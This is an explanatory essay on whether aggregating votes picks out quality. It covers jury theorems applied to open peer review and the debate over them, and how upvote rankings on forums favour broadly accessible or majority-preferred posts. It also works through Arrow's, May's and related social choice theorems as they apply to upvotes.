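Arvan and colleagues made the fullest attempt to apply jury theorems to published work. They argue that open review would sort papers better than journals do because it would give each paper more reviews, and more reviews lead to a better verdict.

Papers can be judged on more reviews on average even if academics spend no more time reviewing. Journals normally ignore reports that other journals commissioned. If three journals each obtain two reports and reject a paper, and a fourth then obtains two more, academics have written eight reports but the last editor decides on two. Public reviews would accumulate. Revisions would make some of them out of date, but papers would still have more current reviews on average as long as authors revised less often than they now resubmit. Arvan and colleagues admit that the evidence on whether academics would volunteer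 is anecdotal. They also expect reviews to be spread unevenly, with good papers attracting more because readers notice high scores. For the same reason, an obscure paper might get none, whereas a journal would have found it two referees.

Condorcet's theorem covers only a yes-or-no verdict, so they prove two further versions. The simpler one assumes that scores scatter independently around a paper's quality q, with variance σ². The average of n scores then has variance σ²/n, so the chance of ranking two papers in the wrong order shrinks towards zero as n grows. If two papers have qualities of 6.5 and 6 on a ten-point scale, and scores have a standard deviation of 1.5, the worse paper gets the higher average about 34 per cent of the time with three reviewers for each paper, 10 per cent with thirty and 1 per cent with a hundred.

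If a 7 from one reviewer doesn't mean the same as a 7 from another, an average has little meaning, so Arvan and colleagues suggest using the median. A theorem that the philosopher Michael Morreau published in 2021 supports this suggestion. As the number of reviewers grows, the median grade becomes more likely to be correct, provided that the chances of grading too high and too low differ by less than the chance of grading exactly right. Reviewers who are right 30 per cent of the time, too generous 45 per cent and too harsh 25 per cent meet this condition, since 45 and 25 differ by 20 points, which is less than 30.

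The more elaborate version includes the reviewers' reasons. A paper has m features, such as how far it generalises its results. Each feature has a best value, and too much or too little makes the paper worse. Arvan and colleagues picture quality as the height f(x) of a landscape at the point x that describes the paper. A reviewer who misreads the paper, or who values the wrong things, scores it as though it stood at a slightly different point, x + b, so the reviewer's landscape is a shifted copy of the true one. If the shifts b are independent and zero on average, the centre of mass of the averaged landscape gets closer to that of the true one as the number of reviewers grows. Arvan and colleagues call this measure crude, since two landscapes can have the same centre of mass but different peaks. It works well for smooth landscapes with a single peak.

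All of this depends on the shifts averaging zero. If reviewers all lean the same way, adding more of them gives a more precise estimate of the wrong landscape.

### Objections and replies

One of three objections that Arvan and colleagues answer is that trolls or a rival school could flood the site with scores. Besides the separate expert average, they propose publishing the median, which such a campaign cannot control unless it supplies about half of the scores. A large gap between mean and median would be a warning sign, as would many reviewers who had never reviewed anything else.

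Another objection is that the referees editors choose are better judges than a crowd. One reply is that referees of the same paper agree little more often than chance, which leaves little room for a crowd to be worse. In a 1982 study, the psychologists Douglas Peters and Stephen Ceci resubmitted twelve articles to the journals that had already published them. Nine went unrecognised, and eight of those were rejected, many for serious methodological flaws. Either the original referees or the new ones were wrong about each of the eight.

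Low agreement is weaker evidence of incompetence than it looks, however, because referees who are considerably better than chance can still disagree almost as often as if they were guessing. If good and bad papers are equally common, two independent referees who are each right 60 per cent of the time agree on only 0.6² + 0.4² = 52 per cent of papers, compared with 50 per cent for coin-tossers. If each is right 70 per cent of the time, they agree on 58 per cent. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) adds that existing studies don't establish how many reviewers would settle a verdict or show that reviewers who agree are correct. If journal referees prove to be better after all, Arvan and colleagues would weight each score by the reviewer's competence, but this requires knowing how competent each reviewer is.

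The remaining objection is that public reviews influence later ones. Reviewers can still be independent in the theorem's sense, they answer, if each adds some judgement of their own. They also cite studies in which academics predicted whether published experiments would replicate. Prediction markets, where traders see what others think through the price, did at least as well as surveys of people answering alone. But a trader profits by correcting a wrong price, an incentive that people voting on a post lack.

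The main published reply, Seán Muller's *Crowd-sourced peer review*, disputes the claim that biases cancel out. In his model, the established members of a scientific community favour work consistent with their own, so the chance that a revolutionary idea gets published tends to zero as the jury grows. For example, if each reviewer has a 40 per cent chance of approving a revolutionary paper, a panel of three approves it 35 per cent of the time and a panel of 101 about 2 per cent. Under the journal system its author can try again, and with five independent panels of three the chance that at least one approves is 89 per cent. A revolutionary paper can get through because small panels are unreliable, but bad papers get through for the same reason, and a reader who wants journals to filter those out may think this too great a drawback.

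Muller also objects that Arvan and colleagues praise diversity although nothing in their model represents it. In *Peer review as a measurement tool*, an informal commentary sympathetic to the proposal, Debernardi makes a related point about the scores. Some reviewers are habitually harsh, and some dislike a topic, a method or an author. These differences are systematic, so collecting more scores will not remove them. Reviewers also choose what to review, so a paper's reviewers are not a random sample of the field.

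One way out is to change the target. *Learning Checklists to Reduce Lottery Effects in Scientific Peer Review* (2026) treats a paper's true quality as unobservable and instead aims to estimate the average verdict of all eligible reviewers. Enlarging a random panel is then certain to help, because a bigger sample estimates an average better. But the target now includes any leaning the reviewers share, so Muller's revolutionary paper would count as poor by definition.

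Neither side has tested the proposal on real papers. Arvan and colleagues suggest a trial in one subfield, with later citations as a check. Abramowitz, Lev and Mattei (2025) point out that most review panels are so small that the theorem's conclusion about huge groups has little relevance to them. In their simulations, hiring more reviewers was in many cases better than hiring more chairs to weigh the reviewers' opinions.

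### What an upvote feed would need

Jurors all hear the same case and must choose between the same two verdicts, while readers of a feed see different items and usually don't vote at all. But unlike a jury, a feed can pick out the better item without a majority voting for it. Suppose that 3 per cent of the people who see post A upvote it, that 2 per cent of those who see post B upvote that, and that nobody downvotes either. If 1,000 people see each post, A is ahead about nine times in ten. If 10,000 see each, B catches up only a few times in a million. As in List and Goodin's theorem, the better item only needs a higher chance of a vote than its rival.

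That result depends on equal exposure. If twice as many people see B as see A, B will probably rank higher, and more traffic in the same proportions makes this mistake more likely. The theorems therefore apply to approval rates, and to scores only where exposure is equal.

The two posts must also reach the same kind of audience, which a feed doesn't guarantee. Voters must not be influenced by the running total, but in experiments with visible scores, many were. The better post must also have the higher approval rate in the particular case, even if better posts usually do. When the worse post has the higher rate, as on the question about the wing, adding voters makes it more likely to win.

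These conditions come closest to holding when readers can test what they vote on. People who look up a programming question see much the same few answers, and many run the code before voting. Readers of a post recommending a remedy for back pain have mostly heard the same advice and can't test it. If that advice is a cue like the one from school, the first hundred or so votes contain nearly all the information the crowd can supply, and another hundred thousand would add about one percentage point to the chance that the crowd is right.

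## What does a vote total show when voters want different things?

The jury theorems assume that one option is better than another by some standard, and that voters can be right or wrong about which. Much of what people vote on has no such standard. A reader who upvotes photographs of owls and ignores posts about tax law hasn't misjudged the tax posts. If votes only express taste, a score still measures support, but 50 points may come from mild liking among a thousand people or from enthusiasm among almost everyone in a small group.

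### Breadth beats depth

Suppose a forum shows a general post and a specialist post to the same 1,000 readers. Anyone can follow the general post, and 5 per cent of the readers upvote it, so it gets 50 points. Only 100 readers know enough to judge the specialist post. 40 per cent of them upvote it, and the other 900 readers skip it, so it gets 40 points. The general post ranks higher, although the readers who could judge the specialist post upvoted it at eight times the general post's rate.

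Correcting for exposure doesn't change the order, because both posts had the same 1,000 viewers. The general post's approval rate is 5 per cent and the specialist post's is 4 per cent, so the specialist post also comes second by equal-exposure preference. The Wilson lower bound, which ignores non-voters, gives the same order. With no downvotes on either post, the general one scores 0.93 and the specialist one 0.91.

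A post that only a tenth of readers can judge needs upvotes from half of that tenth to tie with the general post. A post that only 20 of the 1,000 can judge cannot score more than 20, however good it is. The site can't correct for this by dividing each score by the number of readers able to judge the post, because it has no count of them. Readers who skip a post leave no vote, whether it bored them or they couldn't follow it.

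Votes on reader comments under news articles show a similar tilt. *The News Comment Gap and Algorithmic Agenda Setting in Online Forums* (2024) compared the features of comments with their upvotes and downvotes. Longer comments and those with a more varied vocabulary got fewer upvotes per downvote. This is a correlation, and long comments may have other faults, but it is what one would expect if many voters give up on comments that take effort to read.

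### Why posts about the community won

In early 2023, the staff of the EA Forum noticed this effect on their own site. The forum serves effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how people can do the most good with their money and careers. The ten highest-scoring posts from 2022 were all about the movement itself, although such posts received less than a third of all karma.

The staff's explanation was that members specialise. Some follow global health, others animal welfare or forecasting, and they mostly don't vote on posts outside their field, but nearly all of them have opinions about the community. Most votes on the forum are upvotes, so a post on which more people feel able to vote ends up with a higher score. The staff compared this to bike-shedding, the tendency of a committee to argue for an hour about a bicycle shed and approve a power station in minutes, because everyone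 understands sheds. They worried that newcomers would judge the forum by its list of top posts, and that an author who got a few votes for a post about a flaw in randomised trials and many for a quick post about the site's font might wrongly conclude that members care more about fonts.

Several commenters replied that the community posts might deserve their scores. One pointed out that the staff had not named a single overrated post. He added that 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation close to the effective altruism movement, listed building effective altruism third among the world's most pressing problems. On that view, a post that improves the community could do more good than a technical one. He also feared that phrases such as "lowest common denominator" would be used to shut down debate, especially by newer members. Another commenter asked who the staff were to decide which posts mattered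 more.

One of the staff answered that her argument did not depend on the community having the right priorities. Even if members themselves think better fact-checking matters more than the choice of font, the font may get more votes, because everybody has looked at it and few people know how to improve fact-checking. This is a good reply because it needs no outside standard of quality. It compares the score with what voters themselves would say on reflection, though that is still a guess.

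One member's account of her habits fits the guess. She would ideally read technical posts, but she mostly reads community posts because they take less energy. She still gives almost all her upvotes to technical posts, to nudge herself and others towards them. When some people upvote what they enjoyed and others upvote what they think people ought to read, the score adds both kinds of vote together.

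The forum's staff then moved community posts into their own section. A little over a month later, *Design changes and the Community section* reported that feedback was overwhelmingly positive and that community posts were still consistently among the most viewed. So readers wanted to read them even when the front page no longer promoted them, which supports the commenters' view. The staff had no control group, as one reader pointed out, so they could not isolate the effect of the change.

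In July 2026 the forum added a homepage of posts chosen by moderators. It leaves out nearly all community posts because, according to *The Featured page*, they are "incentivised enough already". Most other posts with more than 100 karma get in automatically, as a check on the moderators' blind spots. So the staff trust a high score to pick out good technical posts but not to compare them with community posts.

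### The majority fills the page

A general post beats a specialist one because it has broader appeal. A different problem arises when every post has an audience but the audiences differ in size.

Suppose 600 of a forum's 1,000 readers prefer X posts and upvote 20 per cent of them, but upvote only 2 per cent of Y posts. The other 400 do the reverse. An X post collects 120 upvotes from the first group and 8 from the second, for a total of 128. A Y post collects 12 and 80, for a total of 92. If there are ten posts of each type, the top ten are all X, although 40 per cent of readers prefer Y.

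Actual scores vary around these averages, so a Y post will reach the top ten on about one page in five. With 10,000 readers in the same proportions, this almost never happens. More votes make the page match the larger group's taste more closely, even if that group is only slightly larger. With a 51 to 49 split, X posts average about 112 points and Y posts about 108, and X posts will still fill the page if there are enough readers.

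At talks and panel discussions, platforms such as Slido, Mentimeter and Pigeonhole Live rank audience questions by upvotes, and a moderator picks from the top. *Dynamic Proportional Rankings* (Israel and Brill, 2021) describes an audience in which 60 per cent care only about topic A and 40 per cent only about topic B. If people submit enough questions on A, the moderator will probably never reach one on B. *Proportional Rankings* (Skowron, Lackner and colleagues, 2016) gives an example in which half of a population approves of one set of 100 items, 30 per cent of a different 100 and 20 per cent of a third 100. Ranking by approvals then fills the first 100 places with items that only the first half likes.

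### A front page resembles a committee

Choosing the most popular candidate makes sense when electing a president, since only one person can hold the office. A front page has many places, and a reader looks at several. Filling it is closer to electing a committee, where it matters both how popular each member is and whether the members together represent the voters.

In the example above, the site could show six X posts and four Y posts instead of ten X posts. If each reader's votes on different posts are independent, the two pages compare as follows.

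| | Ten X posts | Six X and four Y |
|---|---|---|
| Upvotes from all readers | 1,280 | 1,136 |
| Average upvotes given by each of the 600 who like X | 2.00 | 1.28 |
| Average upvotes given by each of the 400 who like Y | 0.20 | 0.92 |
| Readers who upvote at least one post | about 609 | about 710 |

The mixed page gets 11 per cent fewer upvotes, but about 100 more people find something on it that they like.

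*Justified Representation in Approval-Based Committee Voting* (Aziz, Brill and colleagues, 2014) defines a checkable condition for a representative committee. Suppose n voters fill k seats using approval ballots, marking as many candidates as they find acceptable. A group of n/k voters is large enough to claim one seat. A committee provides justified representation if, in every group of at least n/k voters who all approve of the same candidate, at least one voter approves of a committee member.

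Electing the candidates with the most approvals can break this condition whenever there are three or more seats. Suppose ten voters are filling ten seats. One approves only of candidate A, and the other nine all approve of the same ten other candidates. Those ten candidates win every seat, so the remaining voter, who is a tenth of the electorate, gets no one they approved of.

A committee that meets the condition always exists. We can build one by choosing the candidate with the most approvals, setting aside everyone who approves of that candidate, and repeating with the remaining voters. As long as some group of n/k remaining voters has a candidate in common, each choice sets aside at least n/k voters, so k such choices set aside the whole electorate. Voting rules that guarantee minorities a share of the page start from this kind of reasoning.

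Vote totals can't always show whether a feed meets the condition. With 1,000 readers and ten places, a group needs 100 members. If we count only upvotes as approvals, the page of ten X posts passes, because no Y post has 100 upvotes and so no group of 100 agrees on one. But the 400 readers may like most Y posts without upvoting them. If they approve of every Y post and no X post, any 100 of them form a group that approves of nothing on the page, so the page fails even though the vote totals are the same.

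The condition is also weak. Nine X posts and one Y post would satisfy it even in the second case, because the 400 readers would have one post they approve of. Aziz and colleagues define a stronger version, extended justified representation. If a group has at least ℓ times n/k voters who agree on at least ℓ candidates, someone in the group must approve of at least ℓ of the chosen candidates. Under this version, the 400 readers are due four of the ten posts.

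Readers also stop at different depths, so the top three items have to work as a committee for one person and the top thirty for another. Any rule that enlarges a committee only by adding members produces such a ranking, as *Multi-Winner Voting with Approval Preferences* (2020) explains. Skowron and colleagues apply proportionality at every cut-off, so if a quarter of the voters agree on three items, they can claim one place in the top four, two in the top eight and three in the top twelve.

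A ranking cannot always meet all such claims. Suppose six voters approve, respectively, of a; a and b; b; b and c; c; and c and a. The three who approve of c are half the electorate, so they are due an average of one approved item each in the top two. If a and b come first, they average only two-thirds of an item. The same shortfall affects the supporters of whichever item is left out of the top two.

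Revel, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Representative Ranking for Deliberation in the Public Sphere*, measured how much requiring justified representation reduces total approvals. They used comments about campus protests, written in reply to ten questions in two sessions of about 300 participants each. The eight comments with the most approvals satisfied justified representation on only three of the ten questions, and on average 18 per cent of participants approved of none of the eight. Requiring justified representation cut that share to 5 per cent and reduced total approvals by only about 5 per cent. One or two comments were always enough to meet the requirement, so the most popular comments could fill the other places.

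Theory helps explain why requiring justified representation lowers the total so little. Revel and colleagues prove that if readers fall into g groups, each with at least one item that all its members approve of, then the best unrestricted total on a page of k items is at most k/(k − g) times the best total with justified representation. For two groups and ten places, this bound is 1.25. Their experiment is limited, however, because each participant had judged only a few comments, so the researchers used a statistical model to predict the rest, and because they re-ranked old data without showing the new order to anyone.

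### When a vote means agreement

Readers can also hold different opinions, and then a vote total mixes how much they like a post with how much they agree with it. *The Perils of Popularity*, an essay posted on LessWrong, argues that posts on that forum get upvotes when they fit the community's views and sink when they challenge them. It also argues that well-known members collect votes on their reputation while newcomers struggle to be seen. It offers no data or examples. A reply joked that the further the post's score fell below zero, the more successful it was. The joke points to a real weakness in the argument, because a low score would seem to confirm the complaint whether members disliked the post for its message or for its lack of evidence.

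Two other commenters took the problem more seriously. One suggested letting readers vote separately on whether they agree with a post, as they already could with comments. Another doubted that this would be enough on subjects where many voters have a stake. He noted that a judge with a conflict of interest has to stand aside, whereas forum members vote on such subjects in minutes, often when tired.

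In *Mapping the Spiral of Silence* (2025), Reddit users said how likely they were to upvote various political opinions. They were about 1.33 times as likely to upvote an opinion that fitted the community's view as one that didn't, give or take 0.37. This bias is milder than the essay suggests, and participants were willing to upvote some opinions they would not have posted themselves. But even a mild bias can decide a ranking. If 3 per cent of viewers upvote a post that goes against the community's view and 4 per cent upvote an equally good one that fits it, the scores after 10,000 views are 300 and 400.

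### The case for showing most readers what they like

A defender of vote ranking can say that a front page exists to give readers something they will like, and that a score measures exactly this. In the example with X and Y posts, a page of ten X posts collects 1,280 upvotes, and no other ten posts would collect more on average, since replacing any X post with a Y post loses 36. Readers who want Y can still find it, because Reddit has a subreddit for most interests and EA Forum members can change how prominently each topic appears on their own front page.

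One commenter on the EA Forum took a high score to mean that a post was both interesting and accessible to a general reader like her. If the top posts were all long technical treatises, she argued, the score would be a worse guide to which posts she would get something out of. She also thought that votes could not be relied on to judge importance, because most members lack the expertise to assess a specialist post.

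Another member replied that readers have different interests, so there is no general reader. He would rather see ten excellent posts, three of which interested him, than ten mediocre posts he could relate to. She called this a false choice. In her experience, posts with high scores were usually good, and the problem was that many good posts had low scores.

The defence is stronger the more readers' tastes overlap. If nearly everybody likes the same things to different degrees, ranking by score serves almost all of them. If readers fall into camps, as in the example, the page serves the larger camp rather than readers in general. The defence also assumes that one reader's tenth enjoyable post is worth as much as another reader's first. Anyone who thinks the first is worth more has a reason to prefer the mixed page.

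A single vote can't show how strongly the voter feels, either. If a specialist post saves a researcher a month of work, their upvote counts as much as one from someone who smiled at a joke. Some forums allow a stronger vote for such cases, though one commenter suspected that EA Forum users cast it most on community posts, which tend to stir emotions.

Part of the dispute is over labels. The EA Forum's staff considered renaming their "Top" sort order to make it clearer what karma measures. A list headed "most upvoted" would be unlikely to mislead readers.

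### Who casts the votes

A score reflects the majority taste of the people who vote, who may not resemble the readers as a whole. Suppose the 400 readers who like Y upvote 30 per cent of Y posts instead of 20, while the other 600 behave as before. Y posts then average 12 + 120 = 132 points against 128 for X, so the posts the minority likes now fill most of the page.

Most readers seldom vote. Glenski, Pennycuff and Weninger (2017), in *Consumers and Curators*, recorded everything that 309 Reddit users did on the site for a year from August 2015. For about half of them, votes made up less than 1 per cent of interactions. The participants were volunteers with accounts, so the study left out people who read without logging in, who cannot vote. In a questionnaire for *GuessTheKarma* (2018), an online game in which players compared pairs of images from Reddit, 63.4 per cent of 2,162 respondents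 said they voted on posts, but only 12.9 per cent said they did so in the queue of new submissions, where posts get their first votes. Sixty per cent of the players called themselves heavy users, so the share who vote is probably lower among ordinary visitors.

Reddit has since grown to 116.0 million daily users in the third quarter of 2025 (Reddit, 2025), and the habits of a few hundred volunteers a decade earlier may not describe them. In a 2024 experiment, 520 people joined private subreddits to discuss politics for four weeks. According to *Disentangling participation in online political discussions with a collective field experiment*, 331 of them wrote 5,819 comments and the other 189 wrote none. Commenting takes more effort than voting, but these people had signed up to take part in a discussion.

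Even among voters, a few cast a large share of the votes. *It Takes Three to Converse* (2026) analysed 119 conversations on Polis, a tool where people vote on short statements written by other participants. In a first session, the median participant cast 28 votes, the most active tenth cast at least 136, and the least active tenth cast just one. Most people took part in only one session, which lasted about three minutes on average. These figures leave out visitors who never voted.

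Frequent voters on a forum can choose which items to vote on, so the subjects they care about gain the most. Behrens and colleagues, cited by Skowron and colleagues, studied online platforms where any member may propose a motion. They warn that small, very active groups can flood such a platform with their proposals, make their opinion look more popular than it is, and bury alternatives with wider support.

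Voting also takes less thought than readers of the scores might assume. The users Glenski and colleagues followed voted on 41,540 posts, 73 per cent of them without first opening the post or its comments. Some of those posts may have been jokes told entirely in the headline, but a vote based only on a long article's headline is weak evidence of the article's quality. On Polis, about 25 per cent of votes on the minority side of a statement took longer than ten seconds, compared with 18 per cent on the majority side, but a vote total counts quick and slow votes equally.

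The tilt towards frequent voters grows on forums that give high-karma members extra votes. *Revisiting the karma system*, a critique of this practice on the EA Forum, argues that the members with the most karma tend to be the most committed, and so the most likely to share the group's existing beliefs. Their extra votes then strengthen a leaning that their greater activity has already produced. The effect can be large. If the 400 readers who like Y were such members and voted at the original rates, but each of their votes counted double, Y posts would average 12 + 160 = 172 points and X posts 120 + 16 = 136.

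## Do Arrow's theorem and similar results apply to upvotes?

Even if every reader voted on every post, a site would still have to combine the votes somehow. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining people's rankings into one group ranking meets all of a short list of reasonable conditions. His theorem applies to voters who submit rankings, not upvotes, so it doesn't prove that sites can't rank fairly by votes. But upvotes avoid the theorem only by leaving out much of what readers think.

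### Majorities that go round in a circle

Condorcet, who proved the jury theorem, also found that majority preferences can contradict one another. Suppose three readers rank three posts from best to worst:

- Maya: A, B, C
- Tom: B, C, A
- Lena: C, A, B

Maya and Lena prefer A to B, Maya and Tom prefer B to C, and Tom and Lena prefer C to A. If the majority decides each pair, A belongs above B, B above C, and C above A, which no ranking can satisfy. Whichever post the site puts first, two of the three readers prefer the same other post.

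A moderator could compare two posts and then compare the winner with the third, but the order of the comparisons would decide the result. C would win if the moderator started with A and B, A would win if they started with B and C, and B would win if they started with A and C.

### Arrow's five conditions

Arrow, then a graduate student, asked whether any other method could do better than comparing pairs. In his framework, each voter submits a ranking, possibly with ties, and an aggregation rule turns the rankings into one for the group. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) gives five conditions that such a rule might have to meet:

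- *Unrestricted domain*: the rule works for any combination of rankings that the voters might submit.
- *Social ordering*: the result is always a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a circle.
- *Weak Pareto*: if every voter prefers A to B, the group ranking puts A above B.
- *Non-dictatorship*: there is no voter whose preferences the group ranking must follow whatever everyone else prefers.
- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives*: the group's order of A and B depends only on how each voter orders A and B, and not on where anyone places C.

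Arrow proved that with three or more options, no rule meets all five. Majority comparisons fail to produce a ranking in the example of Maya, Tom and Lena. The Borda count always produces a ranking but breaks independence. Suppose one voter ranks four posts A, B, C, D and two voters rank them B, A, C, D. B gets 8 points and A gets 7. If the first voter moves B to last place, B falls to 6 points and A wins, although no voter has changed their order of A and B.

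The proof that every rule must fail uses the same circle of preferences. A group of voters is decisive if the group ranking must put one post above another whenever every member prefers it, whatever everyone else wants. All the voters together are decisive, by the weak Pareto condition. Now suppose that Maya and Tom together are decisive, and let Lena stand for everyone else. Maya and Tom both prefer B to C, so the ranking puts B above C. It also has to place A:

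- If A goes above C, Maya has got her way on that pair against everyone else, because Tom and Lena prefer C to A.
- If A does not go above C, then it must be below B, which is above C. Tom has then got his way against everyone else, because Maya and Lena prefer A to B.

Independence requires the same result whenever the voters divide that way over that pair, so one person can overrule everyone else on that pair of posts.

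That power extends to other pairs. Suppose Maya can put A above C, and she ranks A first, C second and a new post D third. Everyone else puts C above both A and D, and orders those two however they like. The group ranking has A above C because of Maya and C above D because everybody agrees, so it must have A above D, whatever the others think of A and D. Similar steps extend Maya's power to every pair. In a larger electorate, two parts of a decisive group take the places of Maya and Tom, and one part turns out to be decisive by itself. Repeating the argument shrinks the group to a single member, who is a dictator.

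### May's theorem for two options

Majority preferences can't form a cycle when there are only two options. In *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision* (1952), the mathematician Kenneth May showed that majority rule is then the only rule that meets four conditions. The rule must give a result for any combination of votes, treat all voters alike (anonymity), treat both options alike (neutrality), and make a tied or winning option win outright if a voter moves towards it (positive responsiveness).

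The proof starts from anonymity, which means only the number of votes on each side can matter. Neutrality then requires a tie when the numbers are equal, because swapping the two options would otherwise reverse the result without changing the numbers. Under positive responsiveness, one more vote for either option breaks the tie in its favour, and further votes for it cannot undo that.

In May's theorem, each voter counts as +1, 0 or −1 (Hansen 2009, *Kenneth O. May*), which matches an upvote, no vote or a downvote. Under the theorem's conditions, voters as a group favour a single post if its score is above zero and oppose it if its score is below zero. The theorem doesn't justify ranking a post with 50 points above one with 40, because nobody was asked to choose between the two.

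Sites also break May's conditions on purpose. Extra votes for high-karma members break anonymity, and Hacker News's penalties on links to certain sites break neutrality. Breaking a condition isn't always unfair. For example, a court that needs a two-thirds majority to convict breaks neutrality because it presumes innocence.

### Upvotes as approval ballots

An upvote is a mark on an approval ballot. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* describes the marked options as those above a voter's threshold of acceptance. We can't infer a reader's threshold from her ranking, or her full ranking from her upvotes.

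Adding up upvotes meets all five of Arrow's conditions once we restate them for these ballots. Any combination of upvotes gives each post a total, and ranking by totals can't produce a cycle. A post that everybody upvotes ranks above one that nobody upvotes. No voter is a dictator, and the order of A and B depends only on the upvotes for A and B. Arrow had excluded this kind of addition because he thought that strengths of preference could not be compared between people, whereas adding upvotes treats everyone's upvote as equal. In a 2012 interview quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Arrow accepted that letting voters call options good or bad fell outside his theorem, saying that this "changes the nature of voting."

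Maniquet and Mongin (2014), in *Approval voting and Arrow's impossibility theorem*, proved a stronger result for voters who sort options into two classes and have no preferences within a class. For these voters, upvote totals agree with majority comparisons. Readers who upvote both A and B, or neither, don't affect the gap between them, so A's lead is the number of readers who prefer A minus the number who prefer B. Condorcet's circles therefore cannot occur.

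Maniquet and Mongin also found that the impossibility returns if the group's result must have only two classes, such as "featured" and "not featured". Suppose a site features whichever posts have the most upvotes. One reader upvotes only X and another upvotes only Z, so the site features X and Z but not Y. The first reader then upvotes Z too. Z now has two votes and is the only featured post, so X is no longer ranked above Y, although neither reader has changed their mind about X or Y.

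A site can avoid this by featuring every post that reaches a fixed score, much as the EA Forum puts most posts with more than 100 karma on its homepage. Whether the site features X then depends only on X's own votes. But this assumes that an upvote is an absolute judgment of a post, which may not be true.

### How a post can win 5 to 3 against the majority's choice

Forum readers usually like some of the posts they upvote more than others. Suppose five readers each mentally score two posts, giving each post a score out of 10, and upvote any post they score 6 or higher.

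| | Rating of A | Rating of B | Upvotes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three readers | 6 | 9 | A and B |
| Two readers | 6 | 5 | A only |

Post A wins by 5 upvotes to 3, although three of the five readers prefer post B and B has the higher average rating, 7.4 against 6.0. All five readers saw both posts, voted honestly and used the same threshold for upvoting. A wins because they all find it acceptable, and the upvotes don't record that three of them like B much more. A score therefore isn't a reliable record even of what most voters prefer.

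The result can also depend on the threshold. In an example from *Voting Methods*, five voters grade three options from 0 to 4. Listed in the same voter order, A's grades are 4, 4, 2, 2 and 1; B's are 3, 3, 0, 3 and 0; and C's are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 2. If voters upvote every option they grade at or above a given threshold, the totals are as follows.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upvotes if the threshold is 2 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
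| Upvotes if the threshold is 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Upvotes if the threshold is 4 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Average grade | 2.6 | 1.8 | 2.4 |
| Median grade | 2 | 3 | 2 |

Three of the five voters prefer C to A, and three prefer C to B, so C would win a two-way vote against either. Yet C never has the highest total outright. With a threshold of 3, B wins, even though it would lose a two-way vote to each of the others. Collecting the full grades doesn't solve the problem, since A has the highest average and B has the highest median.

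This doesn't prove that the majority's favourite should always win. A post that pleases five readers moderately may be better than one that delights three and disappoints two. But reading a score as a record of majority preference assumes that readers upvote the posts they prefer and no others, and nobody can check that from the totals alone.

### When the threshold moves

Thresholds that shift with the rest of the page cause a more serious problem. Suppose the site adds a post C that the three readers who prefer B would rate 10. Seeing C, they raise their thresholds and upvote only posts they rate 8 or higher. The other two vote on A and B as before. A now has 2 upvotes and B has 3, so their order has reversed although nobody has changed their mind about either. This reversal violates the independence condition. Counting upvotes avoids Arrow's theorem only if each reader's threshold stays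 the same whatever else is on the page.

*Approval voting without ballot restrictions* notes that studies of approval voting usually assume voters' opinions are already yes-or-no judgements. On a real site, richer opinions have to be turned into those judgements, and this may not happen the same way every time.

*Was this review helpful to you?* (2014), a study of the yes-or-no votes that readers give to product reviews on Amazon, found that reviews ranked higher or lower than they deserved got more votes. The votes were more favourable when a review was ranked too low and less favourable when it was ranked too high. This suggests that some readers vote to move a review to where they think it belongs. Such voting might improve the order, but it means that a "yes" does not express a fixed judgement of the review.

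Thresholds also differ between people. Morreau, in *Grading in Groups*, describes two job candidates who take the same two tests. On a test marked by the generous Mr Easy, Jack gets 63 per cent and Jill 89, and both get a B. On a test marked by the strict Ms Measly, Jack gets 88 and a B, while Jill gets 64 and a D. Jack has the better grades, but Jill has the higher total, 153 against 151. Morreau proved that if the graders' thresholds are unknown and could be anything, no rule meeting conditions like Arrow's can guarantee that combined grades reflect what the graders think. One of these conditions requires at least as many grades as there are things to rank. The result therefore doesn't apply to ranking three posts on a site with only upvotes, but it may apply if readers can also downvote.

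Differences in threshold can sometimes help. Suppose each of the five readers had a threshold drawn at random between 0 and 10, unrelated to their tastes. A reader who rated a post 9 would then have a 90 per cent chance of upvoting it. On average, B would get 3.7 upvotes and A 3.0, in proportion to their average ratings. With thousands of such readers, the totals would recover the strength of preference that individual upvotes don't show. The totals would be misleading if thresholds were related to tastes, for example if fans of one subject upvoted more freely than everyone else.

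### Combining the verdicts of subgroups

Vote totals have another property that rankings lack. If A gets more upvotes than B among both morning and evening readers, A is ahead overall, because the totals add up. *Voting Methods* calls the general version of this property reinforcement. Among rules for approve-or-not ballots, only approval voting satisfies reinforcement along with two simpler conditions.

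Approval rates don't have this property if the groups see the posts in different proportions. Suppose 100 morning readers and 900 evening readers see post A, and 20 per cent of the morning readers and 5 per cent of the evening readers upvote it. Post B is seen by 900 morning readers and 100 evening readers, and the rates are 18 per cent and 4 per cent. A has the higher rate in both groups, but it gets 65 upvotes from 1,000 readers while B gets 166 from 1,000, because most of B's readers came in the morning, when readers upvoted more often. Equal exposure is therefore a fair test only if each post reaches the same mix of readers.

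Adding votes also gives the same answer however a site divides its readers into groups. If each group instead reports only which option most of its members prefer, the answer can depend on the grouping. Suppose four of nine readers prefer A to B, and the site divides the nine into groups of three, with two A supporters in the first group, two in the second and none in the third. Two of the three groups then choose A, although five readers prefer B. Drawing electoral districts to produce such results is gerrymandering.

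Mori (2026), in *The Impossibility of a Gerrymander-Proof Representative Democracy*, proved that with four or more options and an unlimited supply of possible voters, no rule for combining rankings can avoid this problem while meeting the weak Pareto condition and treating all voters alike and all options alike. In his set-up, the rule combines the rankings within each group of voters, then combines the group rankings, counting each as many times as the group has members. The result must be the same however the voters are divided into groups. With two options, one rule meets all these conditions, but it declares a tie whenever voters disagree. Using strengths of preference does not remove the impossibility if they show only how each voter would choose between gambles and cannot be compared between people.

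Mori's theorem applies to a site that merges the ranked lists of its sub-forums, but not to one that pools their raw votes. When votes are pooled, though, the largest sub-forum can fill the page.

### What these theorems leave open

The claim that Arrow proved voting sites can't work resembles a more careful argument by the political scientist William Riker, who took the theorem to show that government by the will of the people is an incoherent idea. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, the economist Amartya Sen instead concluded that rankings alone carry too little information for good collective choices. Sen's reading fits voting sites better, because upvotes add information that rankings lack, although they don't show how a reader would rank the posts they like.

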